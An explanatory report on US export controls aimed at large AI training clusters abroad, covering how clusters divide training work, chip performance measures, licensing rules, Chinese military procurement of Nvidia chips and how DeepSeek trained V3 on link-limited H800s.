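# Limiting large AI training clusters abroad: export rules, hardware limits and verification

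## What a training cluster is and why the United States can restrict it

A training cluster is a group of thousands of AI chips that share a fast network and work as one machine, usually to train a single AI model. The chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point. The largest cluster sites draw as much electricity as a city and cost tens of billions of dollars. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has since tried in several ways to limit how many chips companies may assemble or rent in other countries.

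The United States can limit large training clusters abroad because training a leading model in a useful time takes a very large number of chips working together, and nearly every such chip depends on American technology at some stage of its production.

### How chips share the work

A language model is a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts each next word in a batch of text, and software computes how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. These corrections are called gradients. The software adjusts every parameter slightly, then repeats the process with the next batch. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent leading models at about 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, that many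 would take about 400 million years.

A single chip has neither the memory nor the speed to train a large model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the data traffic of training, gives the arithmetic. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes before training starts, and gradients and other working data typically raise the total to between four and ten times that. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs between 10 and 25 of them just to fit. Even a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, would take more than three years to train on one mid-range chip with a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

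Engineers divide the work in three main ways, and large runs combine them.

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. The copies then pool their gradients so that they all make the same update. This happens only once per update, but the data exchanged is as large as the model. That is about 256 megabytes for the 128-million-parameter model that Avesani and colleagues use as an example, and 200 gigabytes for a 100-billion-parameter model at the same two bytes per parameter.

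Pipeline parallelism splits the model into groups of consecutive layers and places each group on a different chip. GPT-3, for instance, has 96 layers, so eight chips could hold 12 each. Each chip passes its intermediate results to the next, and gradients later travel back. The traffic is modest and runs only between neighbouring chips, but chips can sit idle while they wait for data.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer. The chips must combine their partial results twice per layer on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back, so a 96-layer model needs 384 exchanges for every portion of text. The calculation cannot continue until each exchange finishes.

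A cluster is therefore very sensitive to its slowest connections. The engineers who trained the Apertus model on up to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer reported that communication limits large runs more than the chips' peak arithmetic speed does (*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, 2026).

### The links between chips

The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect. Inside a server or rack, Nvidia's chips exchange data over NVLink, a very fast short-range connection. Between racks, data travels more slowly through network switches. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside an NVLink group, while data parallelism can run over the wider network. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, a paper from Nvidia, that tensor-parallel traffic is fast only within an NVLink group, which limits how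 many chips can usefully share a layer.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta engineers, describes a full-size cluster network with three layers of switches. The first connects the chips in a rack, the second connects the racks in a zone, and the third connects the zones in a building and the building to its neighbours. A cluster of more than 100,000 chips often needs several buildings. A message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. The links between zones can also carry only about a third of what the chips could send at once.

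Skilled engineers can hide most of this delay by sending data while the chips are doing other calculations. Fan and colleagues ran a model of 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and reached 13 × 10^18 useful operations a second. When they tripled the cluster from 4,096 chips and enlarged the workload to match, each chip kept 98% of its speed. Adding chips therefore increases total speed almost proportionally, provided the buyer also has the links. The same chips with poor links are much less useful for training, which is why some controls restrict the links rather than the chips' computing speed.

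### Heat and power

Short connections are faster, so manufacturers pack the chips tightly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet that is a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, against roughly 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators pump a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a separate loop of water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat into the air.

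SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment and an estimated cost of $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists an Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, as slightly larger in November 2026, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI based many of these estimates on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

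Colossus 2 was the largest training cluster by computing power, with as much as 1.1 million H100s. The record in August 2024 was 80,000, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since.

A site is not always one cluster, however. Its buildings may not share a network, and several customers can share the site, as Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes that site in parts, the first two being clusters of about 110,000 processors each. Anyone writing a limit on "clusters" has to decide whether it applies to a whole site, each networked group of processors or each customer's share.

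### How the number of chips sets the training time

The time a training run takes is its total FLOP divided by the cluster's speed. That speed is the number of chips, times each chip's peak operations per second, times utilisation (the share of that peak that goes into useful work).

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose each H100 chip can do 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40%. Then 1,000 chips do 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second and would take a little over five years to complete the training run. With 50,000 chips, it would take about 38 days.

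| H100s | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | A run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2 years | 40 years | 198 years |
| 10,000 | 191 days | 4 years | 20 years |
| 50,000 | 38 days | 289 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 19 days | 145 days | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2 days | 14 days | 72 days |

The assumptions are crude, since utilisation varies from run to run, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The same formula gives 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP for those ranges, and Epoch AI's own estimate of about 4 × 10^26 falls within that range.

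A developer with few chips could in principle spend five years on a training run, but the result would be obsolete. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a rival who starts later, with better ones, finishes first. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. To finish within nine months, a run the size of GPT-5's needs at least 7,000 H100s, and one the size of Grok 4's needs about 54,000.

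Those minimums keep rising. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released by xAI a year earlier, as the largest known training run, and estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year. If that trend held, the biggest run of mid-2026 would have been around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP (the last column of the table), though this extrapolation is not an estimate for any particular model. An Epoch AI analyst told the publication Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that even a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could train GPT-5 in under six weeks but would need four years for a run of the extrapolated size. The effect of any fixed limit on chip numbers therefore changes each year.

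The size of the final training run is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although it very likely took less computing power to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Ostrovsky points out that companies use many times as much computing power on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run. Much of that work can run on smaller groups of chips.

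### Measuring chips: TPP and H100-equivalents

The US export rules measure a chip's computing power in total processing performance, or TPP, which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by the length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it is working with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion, but its TPP is still roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

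The official quotas fit this arithmetic. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to a rule of January 2025, equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips and 26.9 million with about 1,700. Both work out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, so the chip is an H100 or something very close to it. The rules also use performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres.

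Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single H100, so a chip that is two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5. Colossus 2 can do about 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second gives the 1.1 million mentioned above.

Both units measure only arithmetic. A thousand H100s in a thousand separate offices have the same total TPP as a thousand linked by a fast network in one hall, but only the second group could train a large model.

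### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

AI chip design is unusually concentrated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* counts about 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers up to the end of 2025. Nvidia, an American company, accounted for about half of them and for more than 66% of the computing capacity. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the others. China's Huawei accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025.

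Most of these designers own no chip factories. They send their designs to TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The fast memory in each package comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon. Huawei is the exception because US controls cut it off from TSMC, and its chips come from a separate manufacturing chain.

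The buyers are mostly large cloud and AI companies. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, so 50,000 of them cost about $1.7 billion, not including the building, network or power supply. Some leading developers own few chips and mainly rent computing power from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI, for example, uses Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas.

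### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An export licence is permission from BIS to send particular items to a particular recipient. The licence requirement also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and, for some items, transfers within a country. BIS publishes in advance how it will treat applications. An exporter can expect approval under a "presumption of approval" and almost certain refusal under a "presumption of denial". Under "case-by-case review", the outcome is open.

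Some licence requirements depend on the item and its destination, and an exporter that ships without a required licence breaks the rules even if it didn't know it needed one. End-use controls instead require a licence because of what someone will do with the item, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, and they apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use. Morgan Lewis' legal guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that knowledge includes being aware of a "high probability" of that use. In July 2025 BIS used this wider definition in a settlement that cost an exporter $140 million. General Prohibition 10 also forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that it was exported in violation of the rules, so it covers banks and data-centre operators that may not consider themselves exporters.

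Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so US export rules would have little effect if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rules extend the controls to certain goods made abroad, even if those goods never enter the country. The rule for advanced chips covers a foreign-made chip if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. It also covers a chip if the foreign factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is itself the direct product of such technology.

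Nvidia designs its chips with US technology, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, in a plant that relies partly on American equipment. Either fact can bring a chip under the EAR. If the chip's performance is above the threshold, anyone shipping it from Taiwan to a data centre in China needs a licence from BIS, just as they would if they were shipping it from California. The EAR can also cover a chip whose designer has no American connection, because of the equipment in the factory.

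In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that certain advanced Chinese chips probably needed a US licence too, because their design or production probably drew on US technology, and that anyone using them without authorisation risks penalties. It is doubtful that the guidance achieves much inside China. The threat of penalties works on TSMC, banks and cloud companies because they need American suppliers, customers or dollars, but a company that Washington has already cut off has less to lose.

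Export controls are harder to apply to rented computing. An export licence covers a physical item sent to a recipient, but a Chinese company that rents time on a cluster in Malaysia receives only the results of the computation. Morgan Lewis noted in February 2026 that the United States had no comprehensive ban on Chinese access to data centres. BIS relied instead on end-use controls and warnings to suppliers. In May 2025, it advised suppliers to look closely at any data centre able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, and to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company could not confirm that its users had their headquarters outside China.

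## Why large clusters are treated as a military matter

The United States justifies its limits on large clusters mainly by their military uses, but the uses that officials name have changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, focused mostly on supercomputers. It said China was using them to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to speed up military planning. The Bureau's revised *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added that China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to improve the same weapons.

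The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its current list of threats in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule on rented computing power. BIS warned that an adversary with enough of that power could train and run models for "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons". The list also includes cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and weaponized disinformation. It omits mass surveillance, which BIS had named as a danger in January 2025, along with chemical and biological weapons and offensive cyber operations.

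These statements combine three arguments: that supercomputers simulate weapons, that only large clusters can train the most capable AI models, and that a large cluster can run thousands of copies of such a model at once. These uses require very different numbers of chips, and not all of them require the chips to share a network.

### Simulating weapons

Engineers simulate an explosion, or the air flowing around a missile, by dividing the space into small cells. The computer works out the pressure, temperature and movement in every cell a tiny fraction of a second later, then repeats this many thousands of times. Each cell's state depends on its neighbours, so the chips have to exchange results at every step. A large simulation therefore needs fast links between its chips, as a training run does.

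More chips allow a weapons simulation to use smaller cells and be run more times, but there is no fixed number at which simulation becomes possible. In 2022 BIS was worried about "exascale" machines, which do at least 10^18 operations a second. Weapons simulations normally use precise 64-bit numbers. An H100 does at most about 67 trillion operations a second on these, roughly a fifteenth of its speed on the 16-bit numbers common in AI. Reaching exascale with 64-bit numbers would therefore take around 15,000 H100s.

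Engineers can also do useful work with far fewer chips. In April 2026 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought time on at least 24 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to simulate structures and fluid flow. The contract was worth 375,000 yuan (about $50,000), according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

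BIS had particular Chinese machines in mind. In 2015 it had put four organisations on the Entity List, its export blacklist, because of supercomputers it believed China was using for work on nuclear explosives. It added five more in 2019 over exascale computing and military ties. The blacklist does not always work. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a blacklisted centre that was still obtaining Nvidia products in November 2026.

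A country can design nuclear weapons without a large computer. ASCI Red, the first machine to reach a trillion operations a second, began running at an American weapons laboratory in December 1996, four years after the last US nuclear test. Engineers used slower machines to design the warheads that the United States now deploys, and a single H100 is dozens of times faster than ASCI Red. The US weapons laboratories want much bigger computers today because they no longer test warheads and have to calculate in detail how an ageing or modified one would behave. Simulation is a reasonable ground for restricting scientific supercomputers, but it does little to explain why a limit on AI chips should be set at 50,000 or 100,000.

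### Training frontier models

The case for limiting the size of clusters depends mostly on training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade law firm's summary of the January 2025 rule, describes large clusters as necessary to train the most advanced models. Training-time arithmetic supports this, because a run of the size extrapolated for mid-2026 needs about 270,000 H100s to finish within nine months. Those chips have to share a network, so a limit on cluster size would directly affect such training runs.

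The argument also assumes, plausibly, that frontier models are valuable to a military. A model that writes software well can also look for flaws in other people's software and write programs that exploit them. It can translate and sort more intercepted material than analysts could read, and write simulation code for weapons engineers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, argued in April 2025 that frontier models were quickly becoming capable in areas critical to national security.

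In January 2025 BIS was worried that models would give malicious people access to tools for chemical and biological weapons that had previously required specialised skills. Such access would help a small group more than a state, which already has its own weapons scientists.

The military concern also depends on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, being able to obtain the models, since it does not seem to train the best ones itself. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* in April 2026, before a congressional debate on new export controls. They write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models. They also found the PLA asking suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba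 and iFlytek. Many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were developed using American-designed chips.

So a limit on clusters would affect the Chinese military indirectly. It would first have to slow down civilian companies, which would later leave the military with worse models to buy than it would otherwise have had.

### Running many copies at once

Running a trained model (inference) takes much less memory than training it. A 100-billion-parameter model that needs 10 to 25 H100s for training can fit on three for inference. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could therefore hold about 33,000 copies, each able to handle several requests at a time. An intelligence service could use them all to search for software flaws or read stolen documents.

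The three chips that hold one copy of the model need fast links to each other, but the copies can work separately, exchanging only instructions and results over an ordinary network. Thirty-three thousand copies would therefore work about as well in a hundred small buildings as in one huge one. A limit on the size of each cluster does not prevent someone from running that many copies, although a limit on the total number of chips would.

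IFP's 2025 paper adds that running models had become part of developing them. Developers use existing models to generate text for training new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked, so the model has to run a great deal. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they use more computing per question. A chip that is mediocre for training can therefore still help a developer at the frontier. IFP estimated that Nvidia's H20, made for China, ran models 20% faster than an H100 but was much slower at training them.

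At the time, three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, more than six times the number of chips in Colossus, then the world's largest cluster. IFP calculated that the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each, to keep every site below the legal threshold for a supercomputer. IFP thought this unlikely because AI data centres benefit so much from scale. That is a strong argument about training, but the buyers could still have used the 500 smaller sites to run copies of a finished model, with some inconvenience.

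John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August 2025 that export policy had focused too much on particular kinds of chip and too little on China's total computing power. He warned that the controls would otherwise suffer "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", and suggested keeping that total, domestic and imported, to no more than 10% of America's.

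### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Most of the public evidence comes from procurement notices, in which the PLA invites companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. Military units wanted software to predict unrest from news and social media, detect American ships and submarines, and create deepfakes. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

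Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They saw only unclassified notices, and these have since disappeared from the internet, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

Signed contracts are better evidence of what a unit got than notices, which show what it wanted. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 military AI contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the military still led the field, so the PLA depended only partly on commercial AI companies.

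Several notices name American chips. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The laboratory wanted to use two openly available models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, to study how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors. If the larger model has 70 billion parameters, as its name suggests, two H100s can hold it. Retraining all of it would take 7 to 18 if training needs four to ten times as much memory. Sixteen chips are therefore about right for adapting an existing model, but training a frontier model would take thousands of times as many.

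Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, found the same demand on a larger scale by tracing 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records. He concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped the military from obtaining advanced American chips. Sellers often hid the chips inside servers described as Chinese. The same records contain 540 military requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 and its Chinese-market version, the A800 (The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*).

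Chinese military buyers of Nvidia chips included units that work on simulating nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, which relays a *New York Times* report. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers with A100 AI chips to run hashcat, a password-guessing program that doesn't use AI.

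The confirmed purchases tend to be tiny. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, identifies at least 56 restricted American chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million in total. Northwestern Polytechnical's management school bought two H200s, a successor to the H100, in October 2026, and its cybersecurity school rented servers with eight H200s each to adapt AI models. None of these purchases comes close to a large training cluster. A secret military cluster could still exist, but its builders would be unlikely to advertise for the parts.

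There is good evidence that China's military wants to use DeepSeek's models. In a notice from August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents over six months of 2025 that requested tools based on the company's models.

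In November 2026, two House committees cited a notice that specified DeepSeek for a Chinese military cyber range, a practice network on which staff rehearse attacks and defence, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The military wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees identified no real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, several times. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what was discussed.

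Moolenaar went further in his letter of August 2025, writing that DeepSeek itself had fine-tuned a version of R1 for the PLA on American chips, and that China could offer the technology to countries such as Iran, for instance for use in drone swarms. He gave references for some of his figures on chips but none for the fine-tuning claim. It may be true, but the procurement notices do not establish it, because a defence contractor can download an open model and adapt it without the developer's help.

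### How much a military needs large clusters

Critics of the controls point out that many military systems run on few chips or old ones. A missile's guidance computer, for example, must fit inside the missile. The PLA's heavy demand for the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, suggests that old hardware is also good enough for much of its research. This is a strong objection to the simulation argument, since 24 A100s were evidently enough for some useful aerodynamics. But large clusters may still matter militarily, because a small computer can run a model trained on a large cluster.

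Critics also argue that the Chinese military can get such a model for free. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the parameters of many of their models, and anyone with a server or two can run or adapt them. Limits on clusters cannot stop the military from using a model that has already been published.

McFaul and Bresnick reply that the military will also want the next model, and that someone has to train it. Chip controls that hold back Chinese laboratories therefore hold back the military too. This is a good answer as long as those laboratories are the military's best source of models. It is weaker if a foreign company publishes a better one, or if Chinese developers can shorten the work by distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. McFaul and Bresnick note reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories distilled American models.

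*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, raises a broader objection about the link between chips and ability. It argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, and that small models are becoming more valuable for particular tasks. Its main example is DeepSeek, which matched expensive American models at much lower cost. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on only 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a modified version of the H100.

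Supporters of controls read the same case differently. IFP stresses that DeepSeek's chips were American and that the company had bought most of them legally, before the rules restricted them. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, since a large cluster can use them too. Even Chatham House, which objects to relying on chip controls alone, recommends limiting the computing power available for training.

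The number of chips needed to reach any given level of ability falls over time, while the number needed to reach the frontier keeps rising. A limit on clusters can delay China's access to a particular ability but probably cannot prevent it. The value of that delay depends on the task. A translation system is still useful if it arrives a year late. In cyber operations a year's delay could matter much more, because attackers and defenders compete directly, and defenders with the better model can repair flaws before the other side finds them.

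Nvidia's leaders argue instead that the Chinese military (PLA) would avoid American chips anyway. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive until November 2026, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk, and that China did not need Nvidia to build its military. He had an obvious commercial interest, but some evidence supports him. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick studied require domestic technology. Reuters also found that organisations linked to the PLA were seeking and using Huawei chips (Taipei Times, 2025), though it could not confirm a wider shift to domestic hardware (BusinessWorld).

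The procurement records show that PLA units kept asking for Nvidia chips for years after the controls began, which contradicts Huang's account of what the military does. In November 2026 a congressional commission on China concluded that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia chips, and that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trailed the American ones (AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026)).

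He has a better case on what the military strictly needs. According to Moolenaar's letter, the Commerce Department expected Huawei to produce up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The military's known orders, for eight, 16 or 24 chips at a time, would take up a very small part of that, so China could probably equip its military servers without Nvidia.

IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip had about 60% of an H100's performance when running models. On that basis, Huawei's entire expected output for 2025 was equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. That is less than half of what a single frontier training run would need at the scale extrapolated for mid-2026, and Chinese companies also wanted those chips for all their other work.

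## The 2022 and 2023 chip rules: link speed, chip density and the supercomputer test

The United States first tried to limit Chinese training clusters in October 2022, when BIS began to require a licence for any chip bound for China that was both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. BIS also required a licence for a much wider range of chips and computers if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese "supercomputer".

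Nvidia avoided the first measure by selling China chips with slower links. In October 2023 BIS stopped testing link speed and began to measure a chip's computing power per square millimetre of silicon. The supercomputer rule stayed largely unchanged, and in 2025 it became central to a dispute over another Nvidia chip, the H20.

### The link-speed limit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds at once. One was a computing-power score of 4,800, on a measure that BIS later revised and renamed total processing performance (TPP). BIS explained that a chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

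The other threshold was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting all the chip's connections in both directions but not traffic to its own working memory. Chips that could reach that rate after reprogramming also counted, so a manufacturer could not comply by capping the speed with a software setting that the buyer could undo.

Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 easily exceeded both thresholds, with a score of about 15,800 and links of 900 gigabytes a second. BIS said it would refuse most license applications and expected the new chip controls to generate about 1,600 a year.

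The combination suits a rule aimed at clusters, which need fast links as well as powerful chips, but the limit applied only to the chips. In 2023 BIS confirmed that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment, and that these controls would not cover a router or switch even if it met the thresholds. Other export rules could still cover some of the switches that connect a cluster's racks.

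### How many chips make a supercomputer

The second measure applied to whole machines. Section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. One petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. BIS illustrates the space as 6,400 square feet of floor, a little more than two tennis courts, with racks six and a half feet tall. The space can include empty floor between the racks and adjacent storeys.

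A company asked BIS whether the type of connection between the processors mattered. BIS replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of processing cores in one location, joined by a high-speed network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers joined over long distances through the internet do not qualify.

The licence requirement is in section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *“Supercomputer,” “Advanced-Node Integrated Circuits,” and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment End Use Controls*. It applies when an exporter has "knowledge" that a listed chip or computer will help to build, install, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, unless the user is headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

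The list includes ordinary processors and computers. One company complained that even a laptop could need a licence if someone used it in a supercomputer. Another asked for an exception for equipment that Chinese customers had lawfully bought before the rule. BIS refused because those machines need spare parts to keep running.

The number of chips that makes a supercomputer depends on which of a chip's speeds one counts. AI chips have a format called TF32, which takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. It is much faster than full 32-bit arithmetic. The definition says only "single-precision (32-bit)", and the difference is large:

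| Chip | 100 petaflops, 64-bit | 200 petaflops, full 32-bit | 200 petaflops, TF32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,493 chips | 2,986 chips | 405 chips |
| H800 | about 100,000 chips | 2,986 chips | 405 chips |
| H20 | about 100,000 chips | 4,546 chips | 2,703 chips |

A cluster needs to meet only one of the tests to count as a supercomputer, so 1,493 H100s are enough under any interpretation of the rule, and 405 may be enough. A training run the size of GPT-5's would need about 7,000 H100s to finish within nine months. Any Chinese cluster that could train a frontier model on H100s would therefore be far above the supercomputer threshold.

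The supercomputer rule matters for weaker chips, which a Chinese company could otherwise buy freely and combine. The H100 is not on the rule's list of items, since it already needs a licence for China.

IFP calculated that 2,703 H20s in standard racks would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. On a literal reading of the volume limit, an operator could avoid the supercomputer definition by spreading the same racks over nearly three times as much space, though longer cables would slow the machine a little and cost more. IFP adds that the definition leaves out important details, such as whether cooling equipment counts towards the volume.

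Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A Chinese data centre can be below the threshold when an exporter checks it and above it a year later, after the owner adds parts from other suppliers. When a company raised this problem, BIS answered that exporters should assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect them to collect a statement from every computer user in China. BIS predicted that section 744.23 as a whole would lead to five extra licence applications a year.

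### The A800, the H800 and DeepSeek-V3

In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, based on the H100, followed in March 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that Nvidia cut the H800's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and lowered its speed on 64-bit numbers. Nvidia did not change the chip's speed on the shorter numbers used in AI. Since a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to China without one.

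DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Many of its layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back in each of these layers, and slow links could easily have left the chips idle.

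The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the training to avoid that. They saved enough memory to do without tensor parallelism, which depends heavily on fast links. They wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that lets the chips exchange data for one portion of text while they calculate on another. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Data crossed the slower network between servers once, then reached the right chip over the faster links inside the destination server. They did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as 16-bit ones.

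All this had a price. On each H800, 20 of the 132 processing units handled communication and did no training arithmetic.

The main part of the training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the 2,048 chips. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million. This figure became famous, but it leaves out the earlier research and experiments.

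### What DeepSeek's result says about link limits

The link-speed limit did not prevent useful clusters. DeepSeek's skilled team trained a leading open model in under two months on chips that complied with the limit.

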